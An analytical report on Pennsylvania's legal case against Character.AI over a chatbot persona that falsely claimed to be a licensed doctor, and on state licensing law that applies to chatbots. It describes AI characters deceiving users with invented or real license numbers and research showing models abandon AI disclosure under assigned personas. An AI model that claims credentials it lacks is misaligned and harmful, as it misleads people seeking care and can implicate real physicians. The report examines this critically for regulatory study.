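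FIRE, a free speech organization, thought the trial judge had made a serious mistake, and its overview of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, criticizes her analysis as cursory. FIRE's lawyers also tried to support an early appeal. Their *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned that without constitutional protection, the government would have "almost limitless power" over what information AI systems may provide. The concern is reasonable, because a state could forbid a chatbot to criticize the governor if chatbot output had no protection at all. Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, which left the judge's order as an early ruling that doesn't bind a court in Pennsylvania.

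Even if Emilie's words are speech, the state may be able to restrict them. Some speech has no constitutional protection, as Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, notes in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, so a statement doesn't lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. But the justices distinguished that law from laws against fraud and against impersonating officials. Falsely claiming a medical license seems closer to fraud or impersonation, because patients rely on licenses when they decide whose advice to follow. Character.AI would presumably answer that its disclaimers label the conversation as fiction, so the claim isn't a lie.

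The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* matters more for the charge that the company practiced medicine. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado who used only talk therapy, challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors (attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity). The Court sided with her because Colorado was restricting her speech based on the viewpoint she expressed, and it required the lower courts to review the ban more strictly.

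Character Technologies could build on that decision because Emilie acted only through words. If a counselor's therapy is speech, the company could argue that a chatbot's conversation about depression is speech too, and that Pennsylvania needs a strong justification to forbid it.

The state could fairly reply that Colorado allowed counselors to express one view and forbade the other, whereas the Medical Practice Act applies to unlicensed people whatever their views on depression. Chiles also had a license, and her case wasn't about whether a state can require one or punish someone for falsely claiming one. *Chiles* is therefore less of a threat to the board's case if the board relies on the false claim of a license than if it tries to prove that the conversation itself was medical practice.

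The company would also have trouble using all its possible defenses together. If it called Emilie's words its own protected speech, it would help the board prove that the company itself claimed to be a doctor. It would also undercut a Section 230 defense, which depends on the words being someone else's. Relying on its users' rights, as it did in Florida, avoids some of this difficulty.

### Claiming a license and giving care

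The false license makes this an unusually easy case, according to Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and I. Glenn Cohen in the Hastings Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*. Amir is a health lawyer and medical student in Israel, Ravitsky is the president of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, and Cohen is a Harvard law professor. They believe this is the first time a state medical board has gone to court over a chatbot under a medical practice act.

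They see the appeal of acting before a patient is harmed, and they note that Pennsylvania doesn't allege that Emilie's replies were clinically wrong. But they distinguish the act's prohibitions on what someone claims to be from those on what someone does, and they expect the prohibitions on claims to become less useful.

Their reason is that companies can see the danger of letting a chatbot claim outright to have a license. Many already use disclaimers. The three mention Wysa, a mental health app whose terms state that it doesn't provide medical advice or diagnoses. They regard a chatbot that bluntly claims medical credentials as a design mistake, which companies have good reason to fix now that a medical board has shown it will sue. Fixing it would be a success for the state, since the worst conduct would stop, but it would also leave licensing boards with fewer cases they could easily win.

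The boards would then have to show that a chatbot was practicing medicine, which means saying when a conversation becomes medical practice. This is especially hard in mental health, where conversation is a large part of the treatment. A therapist asks about symptoms, interprets the answers, suggests other ways of thinking about a problem and recommends exercises. A chatbot can move from friendly talk to something like therapy with no obvious point where the change happens, and the same reply can be both comfort and treatment.

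An investigator also couldn't tell from the setting alone whether a chatbot was providing treatment. Seeing a therapist usually involves an appointment, a fee and an office or a video link. A chatbot is available all the time, often for a flat subscription, and people use the same window for homework, games and emotional crises.

For example, suppose Emilie had said at the start that it was an AI program without a license, then asked the same questions, concluded that the investigator was depressed and recommended a course of treatment. This might endanger a patient more than the conversation the board describes, but the board would lose the license claim, its strongest point. It would have to argue that the advice itself was the practice of medicine, relying on a very broad definition, and the defense could cite *Chiles*.

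Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen conclude that the outcome will reveal little about the far more common conversations in which a chatbot claims no license but provides something much like care. They suggest that such conversations may need rules written for conversational AI. They point to the federal Food and Drug Administration, which has shown interest in reviewing some AI medical devices through a process modeled on licensing.

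Such conversations seem to be common. The three cite a 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association in which 39 percent of psychologists reported that patients were using AI to diagnose themselves. In a 2026 poll by the health research group KFF, reported by TechTarget, about a third of adults said they had asked a chatbot for physical or mental health information in the past year. Neither figure measures how often chatbots give what a court would call treatment. Most people who use a chatbot for health information probably never ask for its license number.

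The argument seems right about the law but perhaps too optimistic about the companies. White found other services still producing false credentials after Pennsylvania sued. A company with millions of user-made characters has to keep its model from claiming a license in any role or phrasing, which is harder than correcting a single mistake, so the easy cases may last longer than the three expect. They are probably right, though, that the question of unlicensed care would remain open if the board won only on the false license.

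### Where the case stands

As of early December 2026, no ruling in the Pennsylvania case and no formal response from the company appear to be public. The company had 30 days after service to respond to the petition, and the department's chief counsel certified that she had served it on May 1. A defendant that misses this deadline risks a default judgment, but there is no public sign that the board has asked for one. In May, lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) thought the case might lead to precedent-setting opinions on "a host of novel legal issues," but the company's bankruptcy has made that less likely.

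Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company reorganize or sell itself under court supervision. The company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

Pennsylvania's suit can't have been a major cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy filing, since the board had asked for no money in the suit and the company was losing millions of dollars a month. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media, puts the losses at about $8 million to $9 million a month as of August. The filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed didn't address what would happen to the lawsuits against the company.

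Bankruptcy normally puts lawsuits against a company on hold. Federal law makes an exception for governments that are using their regulatory powers rather than collecting money. The board's suit appears to qualify because it seeks only an order to stop the conduct, so the bankruptcy alone probably doesn't block the case.

The sale of the service is a bigger obstacle. On December 2, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that, after an auction, it had chosen Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC to buy the Character.AI platform, including its brand and models, for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the investment firm Octave Advisors is behind Smirks and Pangs. The company also announced a $20 million deal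 to license some of its intellectual property to Disney. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete them around December 31.

The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November goes further, requiring a court order that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026). The investigator's conversation with Emilie would be one of those interactions. Rijo also found that the contract doesn't commit the buyer to any safety rules after closing, though the company's December announcement describes the buyer as committed to high safety standards.

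Forty state attorneys general filed a notice on October 14 reserving their right to object to the sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which mentions characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. Pennsylvania's Attorney General signed the notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale because of concerns about children's data, but the judge allowed the auction to go ahead. These filings are separate from the Board of Medicine's suit.

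If the sale closes, Character Technologies will no longer run the service, and its lawyers could argue that an injunction against the company would no longer stop anything. The board could try to add the new owner to the case or sue it separately. Protection for past conversations wouldn't obviously cover a character that claims a Pennsylvania license in January 2027, but the board would probably need a new conversation as evidence.

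## What journalists found on other chatbots

Characters on services other than Character.AI also claim to be Pennsylvania doctors. In June 2026, a month after the state announced its suit, White reported that characters on five such sites had given Spotlight PA false Pennsylvania medical license numbers. The sites were Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI.

### How Spotlight PA ran its test

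Spotlight PA picked ten popular companion and role-play chatbots from online articles and message boards. The reporter chose a ready-made doctor where a site had one and otherwise typed a description to create one. The newsroom modeled the conversations on the state's test of Emilie. The reporter gave the characters made-up symptoms and asked them for diagnoses and license numbers. Some characters replied that they needed more information and asked further questions, much as a doctor would.

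The result of five out of ten is weak evidence about companion chatbots in general, because the ten were popular products rather than a random sample. White doesn't name the other five, describe what their characters did, or report how many conversations the reporter had on each site. Those five may have done better because of their design or only because the reporter happened to get a good answer.

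ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini didn't claim to be licensed "under the same circumstances," according to White. It isn't clear whether the reporter told them to play a doctor or only described the symptoms. If the reporter only described the symptoms, the comparison is partly between a program that had a role and programs that didn't.

In July 2026, a lawsuit accused OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license, CBS News reported in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. If ChatGPT didn't claim to have credentials, the accusation has to rest on the medical advice itself.

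### Dr. Jenna and the Replika doctor

The reporter found "Dr. Jenna" already on Talkie, which listed more than 37,000 "connectors" and more than 1,300 followers for the character. Dr. Jenna responded to the symptoms by suggesting depression and asking about family history. When the reporter asked for credentials, the character claimed five years of medical practice and gave the license number "12345."

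No one who thought about that number for long would believe it. But the rest of the conversation resembles the one with Emilie, and the reporter did nothing to make Dr. Jenna a doctor. Anyone who opened the character would have found a chatbot that posed as a physician and asked sensible questions.

On Replika, the reporter had to create the character. When asked whether it was a doctor, the character replied that it couldn't give advice and recommended a health care provider. It produced a false license number on request only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor, and it added, "Let's focus on getting you feeling better, shall we?"

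This probably didn't mislead anyone. The only person in the conversation was the reporter, who had just made the character a doctor after it turned down the role. Someone who asks a friend to play a doctor isn't deceived when the friend plays along, and a made-up license number is part of the role. Replika could fairly say that its chatbot responded appropriately until the reporter pushed it.

On the other hand, many users of general chatbots begin with something like "you are an expert doctor" because they hope for better answers, not because they are playing a game. A user who did this on Replika might think the instruction had given the chatbot some medical ability, and might take the license number as confirmation. The reporter had also supplied only the role, and the model produced the number itself. A user who asks for a license number may be trying to find out whether the chatbot is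 really qualified.

The first answer seems better for Spotlight PA's test, and the second for some of the people who might do the same thing sincerely. Dr. Jenna is the more serious case because its creator knew the character was fictional, while the thousands of people who found it later had to rely on the site's warnings to know that. A regulator with limited time would do better to start with public characters like it.

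### Why a model playing a doctor invents a license number

Kindroid wrote to White that if a user has set up a character as a physician and asks for its license number, the model produces plausible text to match the role, "the same way it would invent a fictional case citation."

This accurately describes how language models work. The model receives the character's description and the conversation so far as one long text and continues it in a likely way. When a user asks for a license number, the model is therefore likely to produce one, whether or not that number exists. Its training data probably included enough licenses and forms for it to imitate their format, which would explain why Emilie's number had a real Pennsylvania prefix.

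Companies train models to identify themselves as AI, and the training mostly works until someone assigns the model another identity. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) measured how much difference the assignment makes. He gave sixteen models with downloadable weights one of four human roles, such as a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience, and asked each model four questions about its expertise, including how it had acquired its knowledge. For comparison, he asked the same questions of models with no role or with the role of an AI assistant.

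The models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8 percent of their answers when they had no human role, but in only 36.2 percent when they were assigned one. The rate was 60.1 percent for a financial adviser and 24 percent for the neurosurgeon. It was only 3.8 percent when the neurosurgeon was asked the first question, about where its knowledge came from. Some models invented medical school educations, surgical residencies and patients.

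So a model that almost always discloses that it is a program in one product can describe its own medical career in another. This may explain much of the gap between the general chatbots and the companion sites in Spotlight PA's test, because a companion site gives the model a character to play from the start.

Diep didn't test companion apps or ask for license numbers. His instructions also told the models that they had human experience, so a model that didn't disclose that it was AI was partly following instructions. An answer that doesn't mention AI also doesn't necessarily include a false credential. The results support Kindroid's account of the mechanism, but they can't show how often its characters claim a license.

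Diep also found a partial fix by running the neurosurgeon role again with one added sentence, "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly." The share of answers that acknowledged being AI rose from 22.7 to 66.6 percent, and the model could still play the role. Telling it to "always prioritize honesty" raised the share only to 26.2 percent. Even with the more specific sentence, a third of the answers didn't acknowledge being AI, so a company trying to stop false license claims would probably also need to train the model against them or check its replies before users see them.

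### WNEP and the real doctor's number

The television station WNEP, which serves northeastern and central Pennsylvania, got a more troubling result. Its headline reads, "The bot gave us the medical license number of an actual doctor." The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania included the headline in a list of news coverage the day after it announced the suit, so the station must have run its test almost immediately. The headline appears to refer to the chatbot in the state's case, but it doesn't name the character or the doctor.

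A model could produce a real doctor's license number in at least two ways. License numbers are public, so its training data may have included one that the model then repeated. The model could also have generated one by chance. Suppose that license numbers have six digits, which allows a million combinations, and that the state has issued 100,000 of them to doctors. One in ten randomly generated numbers would then match a doctor's license.

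Whether the license number is invented or real matters most to a patient who looks it up. An invented number returns no result, which is good reason to stop trusting the character, but a real one leads to a licensed Pennsylvania physician. If the physician's name differs from the character's, the patient may notice, but could also decide that "Emilie" was a nickname or that the doctor was working under a pseudonym, and so take the result as support for the false claim.

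A chatbot that gives out a real doctor's license number, rather than an invented one like "12345", could also harm that doctor. The doctor could get calls from confused patients or face a complaint about advice they never gave. The department would presumably clear this up quickly, but the doctor could not have prevented it.

When a chatbot gives a real doctor's license number, one part of the state's proof becomes slightly more complicated. Investigators would have to show that the license belongs to someone with no connection to the chatbot, instead of simply reporting that no such license exists. This shouldn't be difficult once they have contacted the doctor.

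### How the companies replied

The companies that answered White argued that their products are for entertainment. Replika wrote that it "is not a medical triage service and has never offered itself as one," and that people use it to talk through what is going on in their lives. It also mentioned measures it had taken in response to Pennsylvania's suit, but didn't say when it took them. If they were already in place when the reporter created the Replika doctor, they didn't stop the doctor from giving a false number.

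Kindroid pointed to its terms of service, which say that its characters offer no medical advice and don't replace professional care. It declined to comment on a possible lawsuit. The company told a newsroom that its model will make up a license number for any character set up as a physician. That explanation is honest, but it may be awkward for Kindroid, which can hardly claim to be surprised if it happens again. The company didn't announce any plan to block false license numbers.

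Talkie, Janitor and Nomi.AI didn't respond to questions about their safeguards or the task force. The Department of State wouldn't discuss possible investigations but encouraged Pennsylvanians to report chatbots to its hotline.

### Whether disclaimers reach users

Many of the companion sites, including Character.AI, prominently label what characters say as fiction, according to White. The rest put similar disclaimers in the terms of service that users accept at the start, and make users responsible for checking what the chatbot tells them. On those sites, a person could talk to a character for months without seeing the warning again.

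Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician who directs the Penn State Clinical and Translational Science Institute, told White that she isn't convinced the disclaimers get through to users. She said people ask AI about their symptoms much as they ask Google. She worries about wrong answers because most patients lack the medical education that doctors can use to evaluate what AI tells them.

Research on how users respond to such warnings gives her some support, though the evidence is thin. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice on finance, medicine and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. Readers mostly trusted the passages, giving them an average rating of 3.94 out of 5. The placement of the disclaimer made no statistically significant difference to how much readers felt it had influenced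 them. A few readers trusted the text more because they took a disclaimer about AI as a sign of honesty.

This is a small survey by a high school student, and most participants had a master's degree. People who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.26 from people who saw a banner, an odd result that Todkar doesn't make much of. People can't be influenced by a warning they didn't see, so the question probably didn't measure influence very well. The survey gives a reason to doubt that disclaimers work, but it isn't good evidence that they fail.

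A 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues, which Diep cites, is closer to the situation on a companion site. An authoritative conversational style increased people's trust in a chatbot, and warning them beforehand that it might be inaccurate didn't reduce that trust. A character that talks like a confident psychiatrist has this style, and a notice in the terms of service is a warning given beforehand.

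Gretchen Chapman, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher who studies how people judge expertise, explains in *What Pennsylvania’s AI chatbot lawsuit teaches us* (2026) that when people can't examine an expert's qualifications, they rely on outward signs such as confidence, jargon or a lab coat. These signs are usually reliable, so using them is sensible, but a chatbot can easily imitate them. A credential is an especially persuasive sign because training and qualifications are part of what people mean by an expert.

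But Chapman also considers a license claim one of the easier falsehoods to catch, because a user only has to remember that AI can't get a medical license. Many people are also less forgiving of AI than of human experts, even when the AI makes fewer mistakes. A user who remembers that Emilie is a program may therefore be quite safe from the false claim. It is more dangerous to users who have forgotten this or were never sure, and nobody seems to have counted how many users of companion chatbots that describes.

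Other text on the screen can also contradict a disclaimer. In *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals*, Athni describes Doctronic, a service that markets itself as an AI doctor but states in its disclaimers that it is unlicensed and doesn't practice medicine. Companion sites similarly call a character "Dr." while stating in a notice that the character is fictional. When the notice appears only in the terms of service, users see the title far more often than the notice.

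A disclaimer in the conversation that the chatbot isn't a doctor would be harder to miss than a notice elsewhere, but models seldom give one unprompted. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit, examined 35,055 answers that 41 models gave to questions about mental health. When the question came from a patient or a caregiver, 95 percent of the answers recommended seeing a professional, but only 14 percent included a statement that the model wasn't a doctor or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. Twenty-one of the models included such a statement in fewer than 2 percent of all their answers.

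The recommendation to see a professional may be the more useful of the two, since it tells a sick person what to do next. The Replika character gave that recommendation before the reporter made it a doctor. But a user has less reason to look for a professional once the character claims to be one.

### How accurate the advice is

Kraschnewski also co-authored a study that White cites for the finding that common AI models gave an accurate diagnosis about 76 percent of the time. Penn State publicized the study in May 2026, but the data are from the fall of 2024. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a week-long competition at a university in which 34 students, faculty and staff asked one of four models real or imagined health questions. Nine board-certified physicians divided the 212 answers among themselves, so only one physician judged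 each answer.

The physicians scored each answer's validity from 0 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or more as accurate. Since 3 meant "average," the 76.2 percent accuracy figure includes answers that a physician thought were merely acceptable. Many of the questions also weren't strictly requests for a diagnosis. The physicians also scored how harmful each answer could be, and nearly a third got a 3 or higher. That result is at least as worrying as the accuracy figure, but it got less attention.

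The figure also depends heavily on which models people chose. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro produced 140 of the 212 answers, and 73.6 percent of its answers counted as accurate, compared with 84.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rate for Meta's small Llama model was 50 percent, but it gave only six answers.

The competition's prizes may also have affected the results. The participant with the most accurate entry won $1,000, as did the participant whose entries the physicians rated most harmful. Mingole and colleagues wanted to find dangerous answers, and the competition suited that aim, but its results are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would get one.

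Kraschnewski told White that the error rate is more than double an average physician's, while Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* puts it at roughly double. Physicians didn't answer the same 212 questions, so the comparison relies on error rates from other settings, where the cases may have been easier or harder.

Companies have since replaced all four models with much better ones, so 76 percent is probably too low for today's leading chatbots. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reported in April 2026 on a newer study, which suggests that accuracy depends on how much information a model has about the patient. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, found that models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time when they had complete information about a case. But more than 80 percent of the time, the models failed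 to give an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Someone who tells a companion chatbot about feeling sad and tired gives it very little information, and needs that list more than a single confident answer.

Neither study tested a companion chatbot. A character like Dr. Jenna may run on a weaker model than the leading assistants and is instructed to stay in a role, so its advice could be considerably worse than the advice in these studies. The physicians in Mingole and colleagues' study gave some of the lowest scores for quality of information in psychiatry, the field that both Emilie and Dr. Jenna strayed into. One medical professional the researchers interviewed thought that a chatbot that can't respond well to a person in crisis shouldn't respond at all.

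## Which professions the task force can protect

The task force can in principle act when a chatbot poses as a member of any profession licensed by a Department of State board, including nursing, accounting and real estate. So far it has produced a public case only in medicine. Officials have described its scope in several ways, and there is no founding statute or published order to check those descriptions against.

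### How officials describe the scope

In February, the Pennsylvania Governor's Office introduced the task force as a response to bots that pose as "licensed medical providers." Later in the same release, the office described a broader job, evaluating bots that may be engaging in "unlicensed professional practice," which would include a bot posing as an accountant. Governor Shapiro said in the release that he wanted to protect people from bots that impersonate licensed professionals, while Schmidt, whose department does the task force's work, mentioned only health care professionals.

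The Pennsylvania Department of State begins its complaint page by reminding readers that some professions are open only to people with the right credentials, but it then asks for reports about chatbots that provide "unlicensed health care." Someone who encountered a chatbot posing as an accountant could reasonably conclude that the form doesn't cover their complaint.

These differences don't change the law, because the boards get their powers from the practice acts, but they could affect which cases the task force finds. If the public hears mostly about chatbots posing as doctors, and investigators search mostly for those, nearly all the cases will be of that kind, whether or not chatbots often pose as other professionals.

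### License holders who use chatbots

By May, the Pennsylvania Governor's Office had added a second task that wasn't in the February release. The task force would evaluate whether license holders are "inappropriately using AI companion technologies." The office gave no examples and didn't explain what would count as inappropriate.

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Professional Psychologists Practice Act* (1972) lets the Board of Psychology discipline a psychologist for knowingly helping an unlicensed person practice psychology. The act counts a corporation as a person, so this might cover a psychologist who helped a company offer therapy through a chatbot. The board can also discipline a psychologist who departs from accepted standards, even without proof that a client was injured. If a psychologist left a suicidal client to talk to a companion chatbot between appointments, the board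 could ask whether a competent psychologist would have done that, without having to decide whether the chatbot had practiced psychology.

Cases like this should be easier for the department than the suit against Character Technologies. The board already has authority over the psychologist and can reprimand them, or suspend or revoke their license. Section 230 and the chatbot's disclaimers would probably matter much less, since the case would be about the psychologist's own judgment. No disciplinary action of this kind appears to be public.

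### The licensing boards

The Pennsylvania Bureau of Professional and Occupational Affairs gives the number of boards and commissions as 29, but its list has 30 entries. Grouped by subject, they are:

| Group | Boards and commissions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Chiropractic; Dentistry; Massage Therapy; Medicine; Nursing; Nursing Home Administrators; Occupational Therapy; Optometry; Osteopathic Medicine; Pharmacy; Physical Therapy; Podiatry; Speech-Language Pathology and Audiology; Veterinary Medicine | 14 |
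| Mental health | Psychology; Social Workers, Marriage and Family Therapists and Professional Counselors | 2 |
| Business and transport | Accountancy; Auctioneer Examiners; Navigation Commission; Vehicle Manufacturers, Dealers and Salespersons | 4 |
| Building and property | Architects; Certified Real Estate Appraisers; Crane Operators; Electricians; Engineers, Land Surveyors and Geologists; Landscape Architects; Real Estate Commission | 7 |
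| Personal services | Barber Examiners; Cosmetology; Funeral Directors | 3 |

The extra entry may be Electricians. Pennsylvania's Act 108 created statewide licensing for them in late October 2026, according to The Bradford Era's *Pennsylvania establishes statewide licensing for electricians* (2026). The June version of the bill, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1260* (2026), would have established a State Board of Electrical Licensure.

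The Board of Medicine can seek injunctions covering medicine and "other areas of practice" that need its license, such as the work of physician assistants. Osteopathic physicians have their own board, so a character that claimed to be one would be a matter for the Board of Osteopathic Medicine.

A little over half of the boards deal with health or mental health, so an emphasis on health care leaves out many professions but probably few of the dangerous cases. A chatbot can claim to be a licensed barber or crane operator, but it can't do the work, so the claim is unlikely to hurt anyone. Accountants and engineers are different because much of their work is advice, which a chatbot can give.

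### Professions licensed elsewhere

The department's boards don't license lawyers, teachers or insurance agents. The state Supreme Court admits lawyers, and Pennsylvania's Judicial Code makes it a crime to practice law or pose as a lawyer without being admitted. Prosecutors can bring charges, and a county court can issue an injunction. The Insurance Department licenses insurance agents and can act against people who sell policies without a license.

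Teachers are a less obvious case. The Department of Education certifies public school teachers, but a private tutor generally doesn't need a certificate. If a tutoring chatbot falsely claimed to be certified, the Attorney General would probably be better suited to handle the complaint, under the consumer protection law.

Even some health care jobs are outside the licensing boards' authority. For example, the Pennsylvania Department of State sends complaints about certified nurse aides to the Department of Health. The task force could forward a report about a chatbot that claimed to be a nurse aide, but a licensing board would have a case only if the chatbot also claimed to be a nurse or did a nurse's work.

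### Fines for unlicensed practice

The Board of Medicine did not seek money from Character Technologies, but the licensing boards can impose fines in their own proceedings. Section 3108 of the state's licensing code, which CounselStack reproduces, lets them fine an unlicensed person up to $10,000 for each violation of a practice act or a board's regulations. The same limit applies to anyone who helps another person practice without a license. A board can also charge the cost of the investigation, and the Attorney General is responsible for collecting unpaid fines through the courts.

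The section defines unlicensed practice to include telling the public, through an advertisement or a title, that "the individual" is qualified for a licensed profession. This makes a false title easier to punish with a fine than with an injunction under the Medical Practice Act, which would require the board to argue that claiming to be a doctor counts as practicing medicine. A chatbot company could argue that its character isn't an individual, but that wouldn't affect the boards' additional power to fine any unlicensed person who violates a practice act.

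The possible size of a fine is less clear, because Section 3108 doesn't explain how to count violations. If a character gave a false license number to 100 users, a board might count one violation, with a maximum fine of $10,000, or 100 violations, with a maximum of $1 million. A $1 million fine might worry a small company, but $10,000 would be trivial for most companies. A company in bankruptcy might not pay either amount, because the exception that lets regulators continue their cases generally doesn't let them collect money.

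### A character that calls itself a psychologist

The psychologists' act bars anyone without a license from presenting themselves to the public by a title or description of services that includes "psychologist," "psychology" or "psychological." A character named "Dr. Anna, psychologist" would therefore be a problem even if it never used the word "licensed" or gave a license number.

The bureau has enforced this rule against advertising. Dezen had listed the Counseling Center of Pittsburgh under the heading for psychologists in the yellow pages, and in 1997 the bureau charged that the listing violated the rule (Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania, 1999). A public character's name and description serve much the same purpose as a phone book listing, since people use them to decide whom to contact.

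The act also covers companies more clearly than the quoted parts of the Medical Practice Act do. Its definition of a person expressly includes corporations, so the Board of Psychology wouldn't have to argue that a company counts as one. Another provision forbids companies from selling psychological services to the public unless licensed people perform them.

Proving that a chatbot practiced psychology is harder. The act defines the practice as offering or providing certain services "for remuneration," and the basic version of Character.AI is free. The company also sells a $9.99 monthly subscription, but that buys faster access to every character, including those unrelated to psychology. The board could argue that subscribers pay for whatever they use, but the company would answer that they pay for entertainment. The company could also point to an exception for "simple acts of persuasion or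 suggestion," though a character that diagnosed depression would go beyond that.

Either the board or the Commissioner can ask a court for an injunction without showing that anyone was injured. As in medicine, this provision mentions unlawful practice but not titles. But another section gives the board a general power to "enjoin" violations of the act, so the board has a good argument that it can stop the use of a title too.

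The act caps fines at $1,000, but a 2009 law repealed that cap where it conflicts with the general limit, which is now $10,000. A first violation is also a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000 or up to six months in jail. When a corporation violates the act, the responsible officer or employee can be charged.

### A character that says only "therapist"

A different statute, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Social Workers, Marriage and Family Therapists and Professional Counselors Act* (1987), reserves the titles "marriage and family therapist," "family therapist," "marriage therapist" and "couples therapist" for license holders, but not "therapist" by itself.

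The act forbids the unlicensed independent practice of clinical social work, family therapy and professional counseling, but its definitions of independent practice cover only people who also call themselves members of those professions. A character that calls itself a therapist and discusses a user's childhood for an hour could therefore fall outside this act, although another board might argue that it was practicing psychology or medicine. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) does not list Pennsylvania.

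The state's case would be much stronger if the character called itself a "licensed therapist." The act also forbids words that tend to indicate a license in family therapy, clinical social work or professional counseling. "Licensed therapist" doesn't name any of these fields, but most people would take it to mean that the speaker had a license in one of them. The company could argue that the phrase is too vague. It could also note that several of the title rules apply to an "individual," and that neither a company nor a chatbot is one.

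If a court found a violation, it would have to order the conduct to stop until the offender got a license. The board and the Commissioner can both ask for such an order, again without having to show an injury. The board can also impose a fine of up to $10,000 under the act itself. The state can't use these remedies if the character uses only the word "therapist" and stays outside the act's definitions of practice.

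### What researchers found when they tested therapist characters

Researchers have tested whether a therapist character on Character.AI gives safe answers, but they didn't study its credentials. For *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025), they searched large chatbot platforms for "therapy" or "CBT" (cognitive behavioral therapy) and chose a popular bot on each. They added bots from major therapy platforms and earlier academic papers. The bots included a "Therapist" from Character.AI, another from OpenAI's GPT Store, and the chatbots Pi, Serena and Noni.

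The researchers typed the same prompts into each bot by hand and judged whether the replies were appropriate. One prompt mentioned losing a job and then asked about bridges, which a therapist should recognize as a possible sign of suicidal thoughts. The Character.AI therapist gave examples of bridges, but Pi, Serena and the GPT Store's therapist did not.

The commercial bots did significantly worse than OpenAI's general model GPT-4o. They also did worse than the smallest of three Llama models from Meta, but not significantly worse than the two larger ones, so a bigger model wasn't necessarily safer. Noni, the only bot from a platform devoted to therapy, scored lowest, replying appropriately about 40 percent of the time.

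In their essay for The Hastings Center, Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen describe what is probably the same study, but they call the Character.AI persona a "Licensed CBT Therapist." The answer about bridges would be equally dangerous under either name, but Pennsylvania would have an argument under its title rules against "Licensed" and not against "Therapist" alone.

The test covered only one popular character, so it doesn't show how most therapist characters behave. It dates from early 2025, and Character.AI may well have changed the underlying model since. The prompts were also designed to be difficult. The result is good evidence that a character people used for therapy could miss a warning sign, but it doesn't show how often this happened to real users.

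*TherapyGym* (2026) tests longer conversations, in which one language model plays a person seeking help and another plays the therapist. The simulated patient has instructions to be hesitant and reluctant to change, as real patients often are. Human reviewers score the therapist from 0 to 6 on several therapy skills and mark whether it made particular safety errors. Longer conversations could reveal problems that a single question would miss, such as a therapist that starts well but gradually comes to agree with a delusion. But simulated patients may be easier to handle than real ones, and this isn't a direct test of the characters on Character.AI.

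The researchers' instruction to the therapist model begins, "You are a professional CBT therapist." A user could create a companion character with nearly the same sentence. The experiment deceives nobody, because everyone involved knows that both speakers are programs. The legal problem starts when someone offers such a character to the public under a protected title.

### Registered nurses and accountants

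The title section of the Professional Nursing Law of 1951, reproduced in FindLaw's *Pennsylvania Statutes Title 63 P.S. Professions and Occupations (State Licensed) § 213*, reserves "registered nurse" and "R.N." for license holders. A chatbot character that introduced itself as "Sam, R.N." would raise an issue under that section even if it gave no advice.

Under *63 Pa. Stat. § 225.4* (1985), the Board of Nursing or the Commissioner can ask a court to stop the unlawful practice of nursing, even if no patient has been injured. As with doctors, the difficulty is that the provision refers to practice, not titles. The board would have a stronger case if Sam had also assessed a user's symptoms or recommended care.

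The nursing law has its own fine of up to $1,000 (*63 Pa. Stat. § 223*, 1951). It covers unlicensed people who practice nursing and people who merely claim to be licensed dietitian-nutritionists, a profession regulated by the same law. It doesn't clearly cover an unlicensed person who merely claims to be a nurse. The general fine of up to $10,000 applies to any violation of the nursing law, so it doesn't have this gap. A board that has imposed the general fine can't add the nursing law's fine for the same violation.

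The CPA Law, which governs accountants, is better suited to cases in which a company makes the false claim. The text on FindLaw forbids a corporation without a license to hold "itself" out as a certified public accountant or to use "CPA" in a way that suggests it is one. The false claim alone violates the law, even if the company never prepares a tax return.

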